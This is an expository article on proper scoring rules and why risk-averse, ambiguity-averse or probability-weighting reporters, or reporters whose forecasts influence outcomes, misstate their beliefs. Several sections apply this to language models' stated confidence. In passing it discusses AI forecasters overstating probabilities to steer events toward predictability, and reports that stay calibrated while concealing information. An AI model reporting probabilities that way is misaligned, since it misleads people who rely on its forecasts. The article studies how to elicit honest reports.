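# When proper scoring rules fail to make AI systems report their real probabilities

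## What a proper scoring rule promises and what it assumes

A scoring rule is a formula that scores a forecaster based on the probability it stated and what then happened. If a forecaster puts the chance of rain at 70%, the rule gives one score for a wet day and another for a dry day. The rule is proper if the forecaster gets its highest expected score by stating the probability it believes. Glenn Brier proposed the best-known rule in 1950 for weather forecasting. *Proper scoring rules with arbitrary value functions* (Fang, Stinchcombe and Whinston, 2010) describes its purpose as rewarding meteorologists for accuracy in a way they would not want to game. Statisticians and economists have since used such rules to rank forecasts and to pay experts and experimental subjects for reporting their beliefs.

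Machine learning uses the same formulas. Developers train large language models to predict text by minimising the negative of the log score, a standard proper rule. Researchers also use proper scores to train and test the confidence that a model states in its own answers. Some proposals for safe AI would restrict a powerful system to making forecasts and give it a proper score as its objective. All of these uses rely on a theorem that assumes the reporter, the person or AI system stating the probability, maximises its expected score. A reporter that dislikes risk or weights probabilities unevenly can do better by stating a probability other than the one it believes.

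### The proof for two scores

Take an event that either happens or does not. Write p for the reporter's own probability and r for its report, S(r, 1) for the score if the event happens and S(r, 0) for the score if it does not. The expected score of reporting r is

p · S(r, 1) + (1 − p) · S(r, 0).

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if reporting r = p maximizes the expected score, and strictly proper if it is the only report that does. They treat the score as a reward. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that most recent work treats it as a loss to minimize. The two conventions differ only in sign.

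Some natural formulas are not strictly proper. The linear score gives r if the event happens and 1 − r if it does not. A reporter that believes the event is 70% likely then expects a score of 0.3 + 0.4r, so its best report is 100%. Gneiting and Raftery describe this score as appealing but improper. The zero-one score, which gives 1 if the outcome reported as more likely occurs and 0 otherwise, is proper but not strictly so, because the same reporter expects the same score from any report above 50%.

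The quadratic score pays 1 − (1 − r)² if the event happens and 1 − r² if it does not. Its expected value is

1 − p(1 − r)² − (1 − p)r² = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)².

The report r appears only in the last term, which is zero when r = p and worsens the expected score otherwise, so the rule is strictly proper.

If a system reports probability r, its log score is ln r if the event happens and ln(1 − r) if it does not. If its real probability is p, its expected score is p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r), and the derivative with respect to r is (p − r) / (r(1 − r)). This is positive when r is below p and negative when r is above p, so the expected score has a single peak, at r = p.

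For a reporter whose probability is 70%, the two rules give these expected scores:

| Report | Quadratic score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.750 | −0.693 |
| 70% | 0.790 | −0.611 |
| 90% | 0.750 | −0.765 |
| 100% | 0.700 | −∞ |

Both expected scores are nearly flat around the peak. A reporter who believes 70% but reports 75% loses only 0.0025 points on average under the quadratic score, so even a weak competing incentive can shift a report by several percentage points.

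### Savage's picture

John McCarthy in 1956 and Leonard Savage in 1971 found that under every proper rule, the expected score of an honest report, V(p), is a convex function of the reporter's true probability p, meaning that its graph never bends downward. Under the quadratic score, for example, a report of 70% scores 0.91 if the event happens and 0.51 if it does not. Its expected score is therefore a straight line that runs from 0.51 at p = 0 to 0.91 at p = 1. Every possible report has its own line. Under a proper rule, the honest report has the highest line at any p, so V(p) is the upper edge of all the lines, and the upper edge of a family of straight lines is always convex. Each line touches V(p) where p equals the report.

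The construction also runs backward. Draw any strictly convex curve V, take its tangent at r, and read off the heights at the two ends:

S(r, 1) = V(r) + (1 − r)V′(r)

S(r, 0) = V(r) − rV′(r)

A strictly convex curve lies above each of its tangents except at the point of contact, so the resulting rule is strictly proper. The quadratic score has V(p) = 1 − p(1 − p). At p = 0.7 the curve has height 0.79 and slope 0.4, and its tangent runs from 0.51 at p = 0 to 0.91 at p = 1. These are the scores a report of 0.7 receives if the event doesn't happen and if it does. The log score has V(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). The gap between the curve and the tangent is the expected score lost by misreporting. Under the quadratic score, this gap is the squared distance between report and belief. Under the log score, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution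 is from another.

The shape of V also determines which events an honest reporter expects to score well on. Under the quadratic score, it expects 0.75 when it thinks an event is 50% likely and 1 when it is certain of the outcome. It therefore expects a higher score on more predictable events, which matters once a report can affect what happens.

In 1989, Mark Schervish used the same mathematics to link a stated probability to ordinary decisions. In a long series of yes/no decisions, each has a threshold q, and acting is right if the event's probability exceeds q. The penalty for failing to act is 1 − q if the event happens, and the penalty for acting is q if it does not. A report of 70% amounts to acting at every threshold below 70% and at none above. The scoring rule adds up the penalties, with some weight on each threshold. Gneiting and Raftery show that the quadratic score weights all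 thresholds equally, while the log score's weights grow without limit as the threshold approaches 0 or 1. A forecaster who believes 70% but reports 90% also acts at the thresholds in between, where, given that belief, not acting has the lower expected penalty.

### What the proofs take for granted

Both proofs work by finding the report with the highest expected score. That calculation describes what a reporter will do only if several assumptions hold.

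- The value of a score to the reporter rises in a straight line with the score. Risk aversion breaks this. Fang and colleagues point out that if the reporter's utility function u is known and has an inverse, the designer can apply the inverse to the score and restore properness, but designers seldom know u.
- The reporter weights each score by its probability, and not by some curved function of it, as rank-dependent utility allows.
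- The reporter collapses gambles within gambles. A forecaster who thinks a coin is equally likely to land heads 50% or 90% of the time has to treat heads as a 70% chance.
- The reporter has no other stake in the event.
- The report leaves the event's probability where it was.

Decision theorists have axioms for the parts of this list that concern probability. Under the reduction axiom, a gamble whose prizes are gambles is worth the same as the one-stage gamble with the same overall chances. Under the independence axiom, mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not change which one the reporter prefers. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a reporter ranks all gambles consistently and satisfies reduction, independence and a continuity condition, it behaves as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function.

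The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known challenge to independence in 1953. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* sets it out as a draw of one ticket from a hundred:

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

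Many people prefer L2 to L1, because L2 makes $2,400 certain, but prefer L3 to L4, because both of those gambles risk paying nothing. Within each pair the last column is identical, so under independence it should not affect the choice. Without that column, L1 is the same gamble as L3, and L2 is the same as L4. No utility function fits both choices, because preferring L2 to L1 requires 0.34u(2,400) to exceed 0.33u(2,500) + 0.01u(0), and preferring L3 to L4 requires the reverse.

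Segal (1990) shows in *Two-Stage Lotteries without the Reduction Axiom* that continuity, reduction and compound independence (improving one of the gambles offered as a prize improves the whole) together imply expected utility. Reduction or compound independence alone is compatible with any ranking of simple gambles. Someone who chooses as Allais described may therefore be violating reduction while still satisfying compound independence, and Segal interprets the evidence on human choices that way. The distinction matters in practice because a method that rewards reports with chances of a prize gives the reporter a two-stage gamble.

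In Savage's picture, the value of each report is a straight line in p because the reporter maximizes expected utility. If the reporter's utility function is curved, the lines stay straight but their endpoints move, so the highest line at p may belong to a report other than p. If the reporter violates the independence axiom, the lines themselves can bend.

### Two failures that leave the axioms intact

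A reporter can satisfy every axiom above and still gain by misreporting if it cares about the event. Suppose a point of score is worth k times as much to it when the event happens as when it does not. Under any strictly proper rule, its best report is then pk / (pk + 1 − p), so a reporter who believes the chance is 50% and has k = 2 reports 67%. Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, gives the example of Democrats and Republicans who state very different chances that a candidate will win. They may hold different beliefs, or each side may exaggerate toward its own party. Their choices among bets cannot distinguish these explanations, because for any rival belief some event-dependent utility function produces exactly the same choices. Tsakas offers a test that recovers only the direction of the error. After the report, the person chooses between two coin tosses. The first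 yields either both a prize and a donation to the candidate's campaign or neither, and the second yields exactly one of them. Choosing the first shows that the earlier report was too high, and choosing the second shows that it was too low. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999), in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, find that an ordinary side bet on the event does no harm if utility is linear in money. Combined with curved utility, such a bet can distort even the lottery-based methods that curved utility alone leaves accurate.

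The other failure arises when the forecast influences the outcome, as a published forecast of a bank run may do. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call a report a fixed point if it equals the reporter's probability after making it. Suppose an event's chance is 0.64 + 0.2r when the report is r. The only fixed point is 80%, with an expected quadratic score of 0.84. A report of 90% raises the chance to 82% and the expected score to 0.846, so the best-scoring report overstates the chance by eight points. The gain comes from the shape of V, which gives more predictable events a higher expected score. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper rule has such cases. They also prove that, under mild conditions, a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 is almost never optimal if the influence is a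 smooth function drawn at random. For yes/no events with a known limit on the influence, they construct rules that make the error arbitrarily small, but the stakes under these rules differ exponentially from one part of the probability scale to another. No rule can make the error arbitrarily small with three or more outcomes. For forecasters who advise on a choice of action, *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) removes the motive by giving each forecaster its own score minus the average score of its rivals, so that none gains by making the world more predictable.

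### How a score reaches a learned system

A human expert reads the rule, considers the payoffs and chooses a report. For a learned system, the score may be a training loss, a reward in reinforcement learning, or text in its instructions. The system's effective preferences are the ranking of uncertain rewards implied by its behaviour or its training algorithm, and the term means something different in each of these cases.

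When the score serves as a loss, an optimiser averages it over many examples and adjusts the model to improve the average. Gneiting and Raftery describe the statistical version, which chooses the parameter with the highest mean score. If the rule is strictly proper, this choice approaches the true parameter given enough data. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies a loss to the confidence that a language model writes after its answer. It takes the model's probabilities for the possible confidence tokens, 0 to 100, and rescales them to sum to one. Training then shifts this distribution toward the confidence level that best matches whether the answer was correct. This process involves no choice between gambles, so any attitude to risk comes from the form of the objective, and a plain average is risk-neutral. If a developer caps large losses before averaging them, the objective changes and may no longer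 be proper.

Ordinary gradient training also leaves out the effect of a prediction on the world. Oesterheld and colleagues show that repeated gradient descent, which treats the outcome's distribution as constant at each step, leads to fixed points under suitable conditions. Hudson lists four ways steering could still arise. The model might itself search for the prediction with the best expected score. Developers or markets might select models by their scores. A model trained on historical data might generalise badly to a setting where it can affect events. Developers might also build powerful models by some process other than gradient updates.

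In reinforcement learning, the model samples one report and receives one score, and the algorithm makes well-rewarded samples more likely. Whether this optimizes the expected score depends on how the algorithm converts rewards into updates. If updates are proportional to reward, training optimizes the expected score. An algorithm such as Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several sampled answers to the same prompt, may optimize something else. The preferences implied by the updates are a property of the algorithm, and the finished model need not have them.

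A prompt can also describe a score to a model that has already been trained. This doesn't change the model's weights, and no theorem guarantees that the model will maximise the score. Its effective preferences are then whatever ranking its choices reveal, and the wording of the prompt may change them. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models the same decision in three forms: act if the probability exceeds 33%, act on the basis that a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or take a bet at 2:1 odds. The three are equivalent for an expected-utility maximiser. The most capable models treated them similarly, but weaker models often did not.

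### What a model's real probability could be

Theorists usually assume that a human reporter has a real belief, but at least four quantities could count as a language model's belief, and their values can differ.

The simplest way to define a model's real probability is by how often the model is right. For answers to which it gives 70%, this is the share that are correct. That share describes a group of answers, so its value for a single question depends on which other questions we group with it.

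Another candidate is the probability the model assigns to the words it produces. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) computes internal confidence as the average probability of the tokens in the answer, (1/T) Σ p(yₜ | y₍<ₜ₎, x), where x is the input and T is the number of tokens, and compares it with a stated confidence from 0 to 100. In a pilot on five items, one of its two models gave a readable stated confidence every time, but the other did so only once, even with the best of three prompts, so some small models provide almost no reports to evaluate. Token probabilities can also understate the model's confidence, because a model that is sure of a fact but has several ways to phrase it will spread its probability over the phrasings. Multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single digit, largely avoid this problem.

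A third approach infers the probability from choices, as Savage did for people. Someone who would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails presumably thinks heads is more likely. To apply this idea statistically, Smolin and Wilder gave each AI model 16 prompts about each of 500 cases in three domains: screening for kidney disease, the deduction game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision. The researchers then fitted one hidden number per case, under the constraint that a higher number makes the matching action more likely. For highly capable models, this number predicted held-out responses well, ranking 80–95% of pairs correctly, and stated probabilities were relatively good measures of it. This is evidence that reports and decisions draw on common information. It is weaker evidence about honesty, because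 the main version of their statistical model uses the stated probabilities to set the scale of the hidden number. If an AI model exaggerated every report in the same way, the fit could include the exaggeration in the hidden numbers and compensate with higher decision thresholds.

The last candidate for a model's real probability is whatever its internal states encode. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models a thousand four-option questions. They recorded the token probability of the chosen option and the model's verbal confidence, which it rated in a separate pass. They then asked the same questions with an option to abstain. Token probability was better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but verbal confidence helped to predict abstention even after the researchers controlled for token probability.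 When they added a "high confidence" direction to the internal activations of one model, Gemma 3 27B, it abstained less, and when they added the opposite direction, it abstained more. Decoding the activations just before the answer showed that both measures captured only part of a richer internal signal. On this evidence, a model may hold several related quantities that guide different behaviours, rather than a single probability that a report could match.

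Calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies, is the usual test of a model's confidence, but a calibrated report can still be dishonest. Suppose a model answers equal numbers of easy and hard questions and is right on 95% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones. If it reports 70% every time, it is perfectly calibrated. But if its internal states distinguish easy questions from hard ones, the constant report conceals that information. Gneiting and Raftery make the same point about weather forecasts that only repeat the historical average for the date, which are calibrated by construction but often give little information about the particular day. A proper score does penalize the lost information. Under the quadratic score, the constant report averages 0.79, while reports of 95% and 45% would average 0.85.

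A reporter can also be honest without being calibrated, by faithfully stating mistaken beliefs. And researchers can improve the calibration of a model's probabilities without changing the model. Kumaran and colleagues calibrated the token probabilities by dividing the model's raw outputs by a constant fitted on a separate set of a thousand questions. This brought the probabilities closer to the observed frequencies but did not affect what the model would report if asked. To test whether a report is honest, a researcher needs to compare it with some other measure of the model's probability.

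## A reporter who dislikes risk or ambiguity

*Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) gives the example of an investor who asks an analyst how likely a project is to succeed. The investor pays by the quadratic rule, scaled so that a perfect forecast earns 100. An analyst who believes the chance is 75% and reports it earns 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, or 81.25 on average. Reporting 50% earns 75 either way. A risk-neutral analyst prefers the honest report because it pays more on average, but a sufficiently risk-averse one prefers the certain 75.

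The analyst can also choose a report between 50% and the honest one. Suppose the utility of a payment x is −e^(−0.023x). The analyst then finds the honest report about as good as a guaranteed payment of 75, which is what reporting 50% gives. Reporting 63% pays either 86 or 60, and the analyst prefers it to both because it is as good as a guaranteed 78.

This analyst still maximises expected utility, weighting each outcome by a single probability of success. Only the utility function is curved. A reporter who dislikes ambiguity may have no single probability. In a common model, the reporter considers a range of probabilities, say 40% to 60%, and judges each gamble by its lowest expected value over the range. A bet that wins a prize if the event happens is then as good as a 40% chance of the prize, and so is a bet that wins if the event does not happen. But if a fair coin decides which of the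 two bets the reporter holds, the chance of winning is 50% whatever the event's probability, so the reporter prefers this mixture to either bet. Under the independence axiom, a mixture of two equally good gambles is as good as each of them, so this reporter does not maximise expected utility.

### Belief against safety

Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion*, prove that when there are two outcomes and the scoring rule treats them symmetrically, a risk-averse expected-utility maximiser always reports a probability between its belief and 50%. The more risk averse it is, the closer its report is to 50%. It reports its real probability only if that probability is 0%, 50% or 100%.

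Chambers, Healy and Lambert (2019), in *Proper Scoring Rules with General Preferences*, work out the best report for a much wider class of reporters, including some with no single probability. They treat a report r as setting the prices in a market where a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens costs r, and a ticket that pays 1 if it does not costs 1 − r. The reporter's indirect utility G(r, w) is the highest utility it could reach in this market with a budget of w. The paper proves that under any continuous, strictly proper rule, the best report is the r that minimises G(r, V(r)), where V(r) is the expected score of an honest reporter whose probability is r.

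At prices r, the two payments attached to report r cost V(r), and under a proper rule the payments attached to any other report cost less. A reporter with a budget of V(r) could therefore buy any pair of payments on the rule's menu, so G(r, V(r)) is never lower than the utility of the best report. The two are equal when r is the best report, so the best report minimizes G(r, V(r)).

G(r, V(r)) is small when the price is close to the reporter's probability p or when the budget is small. A risk-averse reporter gains nothing by betting at price p, but bets become attractive as the price moves away from p. This favours reports near p, while the effect of the budget favours reports where V is low. Chambers and colleagues show that V is lowest at the report that pays the same in every outcome, which is 50% under the quadratic and log scores. The best report is a compromise between the reporter's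 belief and this safe report. A risk-neutral reporter would bet without limit at any price other than p, so only its belief matters. A reporter that cares only about the worst outcome would never bet, so it chooses the safe report whatever it believes.

If the reporter also receives a bonus of half a point when the event happens, the safe report under the quadratic rule moves from 50% to 25%, where the total is the same whether or not the event happens. Armantier and Treich (2010) show in *Eliciting Beliefs* that risk-averse reporters then shift their reports toward 25%, and that with a bonus of a full point they understate every probability strictly between 0% and 100%.

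If the reporter can also bet on the event, its report may not reveal its belief at all. Suppose it wins k for every 1 staked. Raising its report r also increases its payment if the event happens and reduces it otherwise, gaining (1 − r)/r for every 1 given up. A reporter that uses both methods adjusts its report until the two rates match, at r = 1/(1 + k). Armantier and Treich show that with even odds, it reports 50% across a range of beliefs and expresses its confidence only through the size of its bet.

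### Which preferences the theorem covers

The theorem applies to preferences that Chambers and colleagues call standard. Utility must be continuous, rise when every payment rises, and be quasiconcave. Quasiconcavity means that any average of two sets of payments is at least as good for the reporter as the worse of the two, so a reporter who likes two sets equally never objects to mixing them. Risk-averse expected-utility maximisers meet these conditions, as do reporters who consider several probabilities and judge payments by the one that gives the lowest expected utility.

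The definition excludes risk lovers, who report probabilities more extreme than their beliefs and may have more than one best report. For example, if a reporter's utility for a quadratic score x is e^(3x) and it believes an event is 50% likely, reports of 7% and 93% are equally good, and both give it higher expected utility than reporting 50%. The definition also excludes a reporter that cares only whether its score passes some threshold, because its utility jumps at that threshold, and some reporters that weight probabilities unevenly.

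### The size of the error

The formulas are clearest for exponential utility, −e^(−αx), where α measures absolute risk aversion. The best report then minimises αV(r) plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the report from the belief. A larger α gives more weight to the first term, which favours safe reports, relative to the second, which keeps the report close to the belief.

A log score awards K + C ln r, where r is the probability reported for the outcome that occurred. Under this score, a reporter with constant absolute risk aversion α reports probabilities proportional to its believed probabilities raised to the power 1/(1 + Cα). If Cα = 1, the power is one half. A belief of 90% has odds of 9 to 1, and the square root of those odds is 3 to 1, so the reporter states 75%.

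| Belief | Report, Cα = 0.1 | Report, Cα = 1 | Report, Cα = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 59.1% | 55.1% | 52.5% |
| 90% | 88.1% | 75.0% | 63.4% |
| 99% | 98.5% | 90.9% | 75.9% |

The quadratic score does better at the extremes. Chambers and colleagues compare rules that penalize a risk-neutral reporter by at least a given amount for small misreports. Among these, the quadratic score has the smallest worst-case error, measured by the ratio of believed to reported odds. With α = 1 and a minimum penalty equal to the squared error, a reporter who believes 99% states about 97.5% under the quadratic score and 95.5% under the log score.

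When there are more than two outcomes, risk aversion makes the reported probabilities more equal, but it doesn't necessarily move each of them toward the average. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller give the example of beliefs of 30%, 5% and 65%. Under the log score with Cα = 1, the reports are about 35%, 14% and 51%, so the first moves from below the average of one third to above it.

This can mislead someone who acts on the reports. Suppose a project fails only in the third of three outcomes. If the forecaster thinks all three are equally likely, it reports a 33% chance of failure. If it believes the probabilities are 69%, 1% and 30%, it considers failure less likely, but with Cα = 1 it reports a 37% chance. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller prove that such reversals exist whenever there are at least three outcomes. They cannot happen with two, because an outcome's reported probability then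 always rises with the forecaster's belief in it.

### Why smaller stakes usually help

Chambers and colleagues also bound the misreporting of a reporter with exponential utility under any continuous, strictly proper rule. If m is the largest possible difference between the payments for two outcomes of the same report, each reported probability lies between e^(−αm) and e^(αm) times the believed one. They apply this to a quadratic rule that pays between $0 and $10 and a reporter with α = 0.01 per dollar, which they consider conservative because most studies find 0.001 or less. The relative error is then at most about 10%. The actual error is usually much smaller; for example, a reporter who believes 70% would state 69.2%.

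The bound tightens as payments shrink. Dividing every payment by ten divides the average loss from a given misreport by ten but divides the variance of the payments by a hundred, so risk matters less relative to accuracy.

This argument depends on the shape of the utility function. A reporter with logarithmic utility and no other income cares about proportional changes, so the scale of the payments makes no difference to it. If it believes 75%, it reports about 66% under the quadratic rule whether the maximum is 100 or 1. A fixed fee reduces this error because it makes the payments more equal in proportion. Adding 900 to every payment on the 100-point scale brings the report up to 74%. The same fee would have no effect under exponential utility. Armantier and Treich show that if relative risk aversion (aversion to gambles over a given share of income) falls as income rises, smaller payments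 can increase the error. The error still disappears as payments approach zero if the reporter counts them as additions to existing wealth.

An experiment with 301 participants in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso, also tested how stakes affect people's reports. Participants estimated the probabilities of 30 events involving two ten-sided dice, with true probabilities from 3% to 90%. The standard version used a quadratic rule that paid up to 4,000 CFA francs, or about $9. Participants overstated low probabilities and understated high ones, but were accurate on average for probabilities near 50%. When a different group could earn ten times as much, slightly more than a graduate's monthly starting salary, the reports moved further toward 50%. A third group, which received a flat fee and imagined the higher payments, gave reports that were less biased on average but noisier.

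Either risk aversion or uneven weighting of probabilities could produce the bias in the standard version. The effect of higher pay is better evidence of risk aversion, because uneven weighting without curved utility would not depend on the scale of payments. But risk aversion cannot explain why, for events with the same probabilities, the bias was larger when participants had to work out the chance of a sum of two dice, or when a coin toss chose between two possible events. An expected-utility maximiser would treat these the same as the simple events. Armantier and Treich suggest that people may react to complicated odds as they do to unknown ones.

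### When the reporter has a range of probabilities

Take a reporter that is neutral toward risk but judges each report by its lowest expected score over a range of probabilities. Under the theorem, it reports the probability in its range with the lowest V. For the quadratic score, V is lowest at 50%, so the reporter chooses the point in its range closest to 50%:

| Report | Lowest expected score, range 60–80% | Lowest expected score, range 40–80% |
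|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 60% | 0.760 | 0.720 |
| 70% | 0.750 | 0.670 |
| 80% | 0.720 | 0.600 |

If the reporter thinks the probability of an event is somewhere between 60% and 80%, its best report is 60%. If the range includes 50%, as 40% to 80% does, its best report is 50%. Someone who reads a report of 50% therefore cannot tell whether the reporter is confident that the probability is 50% or knows almost nothing about the event.

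Smaller stakes do not help here, because multiplying every score by the same number leaves the best report unchanged. If the reporter is also risk averse, the two distortions add up. With exponential utility and α = 1, a reporter whose probabilities range from 60% to 80% reports about 57%.

Changing the rule reveals more about the reporter's range. If the designer adds one point to the quadratic score whenever the event happens, V(r) becomes 1 + r², which rises with r, so the reporter states the lowest probability in its range. If the designer instead adds the point when the event does not happen, V(r) becomes 1 + (1 − r)², which falls as r rises, so the reporter states the highest. A reporter with a range of 40% to 80% would give 40% under the first rule, 80% under the second and 50% under the original. A risk-neutral reporter with a single belief of 50% would state 50% under all three.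 Chambers and colleagues suggest using different rules on different groups of people in an experiment to test whether their reports reflect real beliefs.

Expected-utility maximisers distort their reports more as they become more risk averse, but Chambers and colleagues show that this pattern can fail in a broader class of preferences. For these reporters, the best report minimises V(r) + c(r), where c(r) is the value to the reporter of being able to bet at prices r. Greater aversion to uncertainty lowers c, but where the minimum falls depends on the slope of c, which may become steeper or flatter at that point.

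### Repairs when the utility function is known

A designer who knows the reporter's utility function can make honesty optimal again by applying the function's inverse to a proper score. For logarithmic utility, this turns a log score of ln r into a payment of r, where r is the probability reported for the outcome that occurred. This payment is the linear score, which is improper for a risk-neutral reporter but makes honesty optimal for one with logarithmic utility.

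For exponential utility, Liu and Saona characterise every proper rule. When payments lie between 0 and 1, one of their transformations replaces each payment s under an ordinary proper rule with

−(1/θ) ln[1 − (1 − e^(−θ))s],

where θ is the coefficient of risk aversion on that scale. The analyst in the opening example, with α = 0.023 on a scale of 0 to 100, has θ = 2.3. The new payments for an honest report of 75% are about 81 and 22, and a report of 50% now pays a certain 49. The analyst finds the honest report as good as a certain 57, so the safe report is no longer tempting.

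The designer can also leave the payments alone and work backward from the report. For exponential utility, the formula of Chambers and colleagues reduces to

believed odds = reported odds × e^(αd),

where d is how much more the reporter receives if the event happens than if it does not. The analyst's exact best report is 62.6%, with odds of 1.67 to 1 and a payment difference of about 25. Multiplying by e^(0.58) gives odds of about 3 to 1, which is the original belief of 75%.

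Both repairs require accurate knowledge of the utility function. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller point out that researchers cannot measure a person's risk aversion exactly, and that it can change with the person's emotional state. A mistaken correction can be worse than no correction. If the analyst were risk neutral, the transformed payments above would lead it to report 97% when it believed 75%.

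Chambers and colleagues propose a way to learn a reporter's probability and degree of risk aversion together. The reporter states both, and a coin toss selects one of two quadratic rules, one with penalties twice as large as the other. The experimenter works out the best report under that rule for someone with the stated belief and risk aversion, and pays the reporter what that report earns. Only the true pair is optimal under both rules, so honesty is strictly best. The method assumes that the reporter maximises expected utility with constant absolute or constant relative risk aversion, and that the experimenter knows which. Other methods estimate corrections from data on each reporter.

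### What fixed payments can reveal when it is unknown

If the designer does not know the reporter's utility function, fixed payments reveal very little. Schlag and van der Weele (2013), in *Eliciting Probabilities, Means, Medians, Variances and Covariances without Assuming Risk Neutrality*, prove that no schedule of fixed payments for each report and outcome can elicit the probability of an event from every expected-utility maximiser. For honesty to be optimal, the utility gained from a slightly higher report if the event happens must equal the utility lost if it does not, after each is weighted by its probability. This balance depends on how much the reporter values extra money at two different payments, which varies between utility functions. The designer knows neither the belief nor the utility function, and can tie each report's payments only to a single observed outcome.

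Liu and Saona find that the problem remains even if the designer knows that utility is exponential and lacks only the coefficient. Apart from reports of exactly 0% or 100%, only two kinds of rule are proper for every degree of risk aversion. One makes payments that do not depend on the report. The other, like the zero-one score, pays a fixed higher amount if the outcome reported as more likely occurs and a fixed lower amount otherwise. This is because a reporter may be so risk averse that it looks only at the smaller of the two payments. Such a reporter will be honest at every belief only if that smaller payment is the same for every report, which leaves at most two distinct pairs of payments. The reporter must also switch between these pairs at the same belief whatever its risk aversion, so the pairs must be mirror images, with the switch at 50%.

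A rule of this kind can still motivate an agent to gather information. Liu and Saona consider an agent with a prior belief of 50% who can buy a signal that moves the belief to 25% or 75%. If a correct prediction pays 1 and a wrong one pays 0, a risk-neutral agent would pay up to 0.25 for the signal, and a moderately risk-averse one up to 0.263. But the principal learns only which outcome the agent considers more likely.

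Nicolas Lambert found a similar limit in 2011 for reporters who hold definite probabilities but may not maximise expected utility. According to Liu and Saona's summary, fixed payments can generally reveal only whether such a reporter thinks an event is more likely than not. Lambert's mechanisms recover the reporter's exact probability by paying in chances of winning fixed prizes.

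## A reporter who weights probabilities unevenly

A reporter may hold one definite probability for an event but, when it compares gambles, give the outcomes weights that differ from their probabilities. Many people treat a 1% chance of a prize as if it were larger and a 99% chance as if it were smaller. Fehr-Duda and Epper (2012) review extensive evidence that people's attitudes to risk depend nonlinearly on probabilities. Such a reporter violates the independence axiom. Under the quadratic score it moves its reports toward 50%, as a risk-averse reporter does, but it also reports exactly 50% for a wide range of beliefs.

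### Weights that depend on rank

The simplest way to model uneven weighting is to replace each probability p with w(p), where w is a curve that rises from w(0) = 0 to w(1) = 1. This can make the reporter prefer a worse gamble. Suppose w(0.01) is 0.055 and w(0.1) is 0.186. A gamble with a 1% chance of each whole-dollar prize from $91 to $100 then gives winning a total weight of 0.55, compared with 0.186 for a single 10% chance of $100. The reporter would prefer the first gamble, although its prize is never more than $100 and usually less.

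The economist John Quiggin solved this problem in 1982 with rank-dependent utility, which applies w to cumulative probabilities. The outcomes are put in order from best to worst, and the weight of each one is

w(chance of this outcome or a better one) − w(chance of a better one).

The weights always add up to one. With two outcomes, the better one has weight w(p), where p is its probability, and the worse one has weight 1 − w(p). An outcome's weight therefore depends on its rank as well as its probability. If w(p) = p for every p, the theory reduces to expected utility.

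Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, built this idea into cumulative prospect theory. In their theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, feel losses more strongly than equal gains, and weight probabilities differently for gains and losses. Their weighting function is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

and it fitted their data best with γ = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. With γ = 0.61, it overweights small probabilities and underweights moderate and large ones.

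This function fits the Allais choices even if utility is linear in money. Lowering the chance of winning from 100% to 99% reduces its weight by 0.088, but lowering it from 34% to 33% reduces it by only 0.005. L1, which has a 1% chance of paying nothing, is therefore worth $2,221, less than the certain $2,400 of L2. But L3 (a 33% chance of $2,500) is worth $836, more than L4 (a 34% chance of $2,400), which is worth $815.

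Tversky and Kahneman also tested independence using bets on real events, without stated probabilities. They offered 156 money managers bets on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index. In one problem, 68% preferred a certain $25,000 to a bet that paid $25,000 if the change was below 30 points, nothing if it was between 30 and 35, and $75,000 if it was higher. The second problem was the same except that both options paid nothing if the change was below 30, and 77% preferred the option with the $75,000 prize. 53% of the managers made both of these choices, which together violate independence.

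### The best report under the quadratic score

Suppose a reporter has linear utility and believes an event has probability p. Under the quadratic score, a report r above 50% pays more if the event happens, so that outcome has weight w(p). The value of the report is

w(p) · [1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − w(p)) · [1 − r²].

This is the expected score of an ordinary reporter whose probability is w(p), so it peaks at r = w(p). The formula holds only for reports of at least 50%, so the reporter can reach this peak only if w(p) is at least 50%.

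Below 50%, the score is higher if the event does not happen. That outcome has weight w(1 − p), and the value peaks at r = 1 − w(1 − p), provided that this is below one half. For the Tversky–Kahneman function with γ = 0.61, the weights w(p) and w(1 − p) add up to less than one whenever the outcome is uncertain, so at most one of the two peaks is available. The best report is then:

- w(p), if w(p) is above one half;
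- 1 − w(1 − p), if that is below one half;
- exactly one half otherwise.

| Belief | w(p) | 1 − w(1 − p) | Best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.19 | 0.29 | 29% |
| 30% | 0.32 | 0.47 | 47% |
| 40% | 0.37 | 0.53 | 50% |
| 50% | 0.42 | 0.58 | 50% |
| 60% | 0.47 | 0.63 | 50% |
| 70% | 0.53 | 0.68 | 53% |
| 90% | 0.71 | 0.81 | 71% |
| 99% | 0.91 | 0.94 | 91% |

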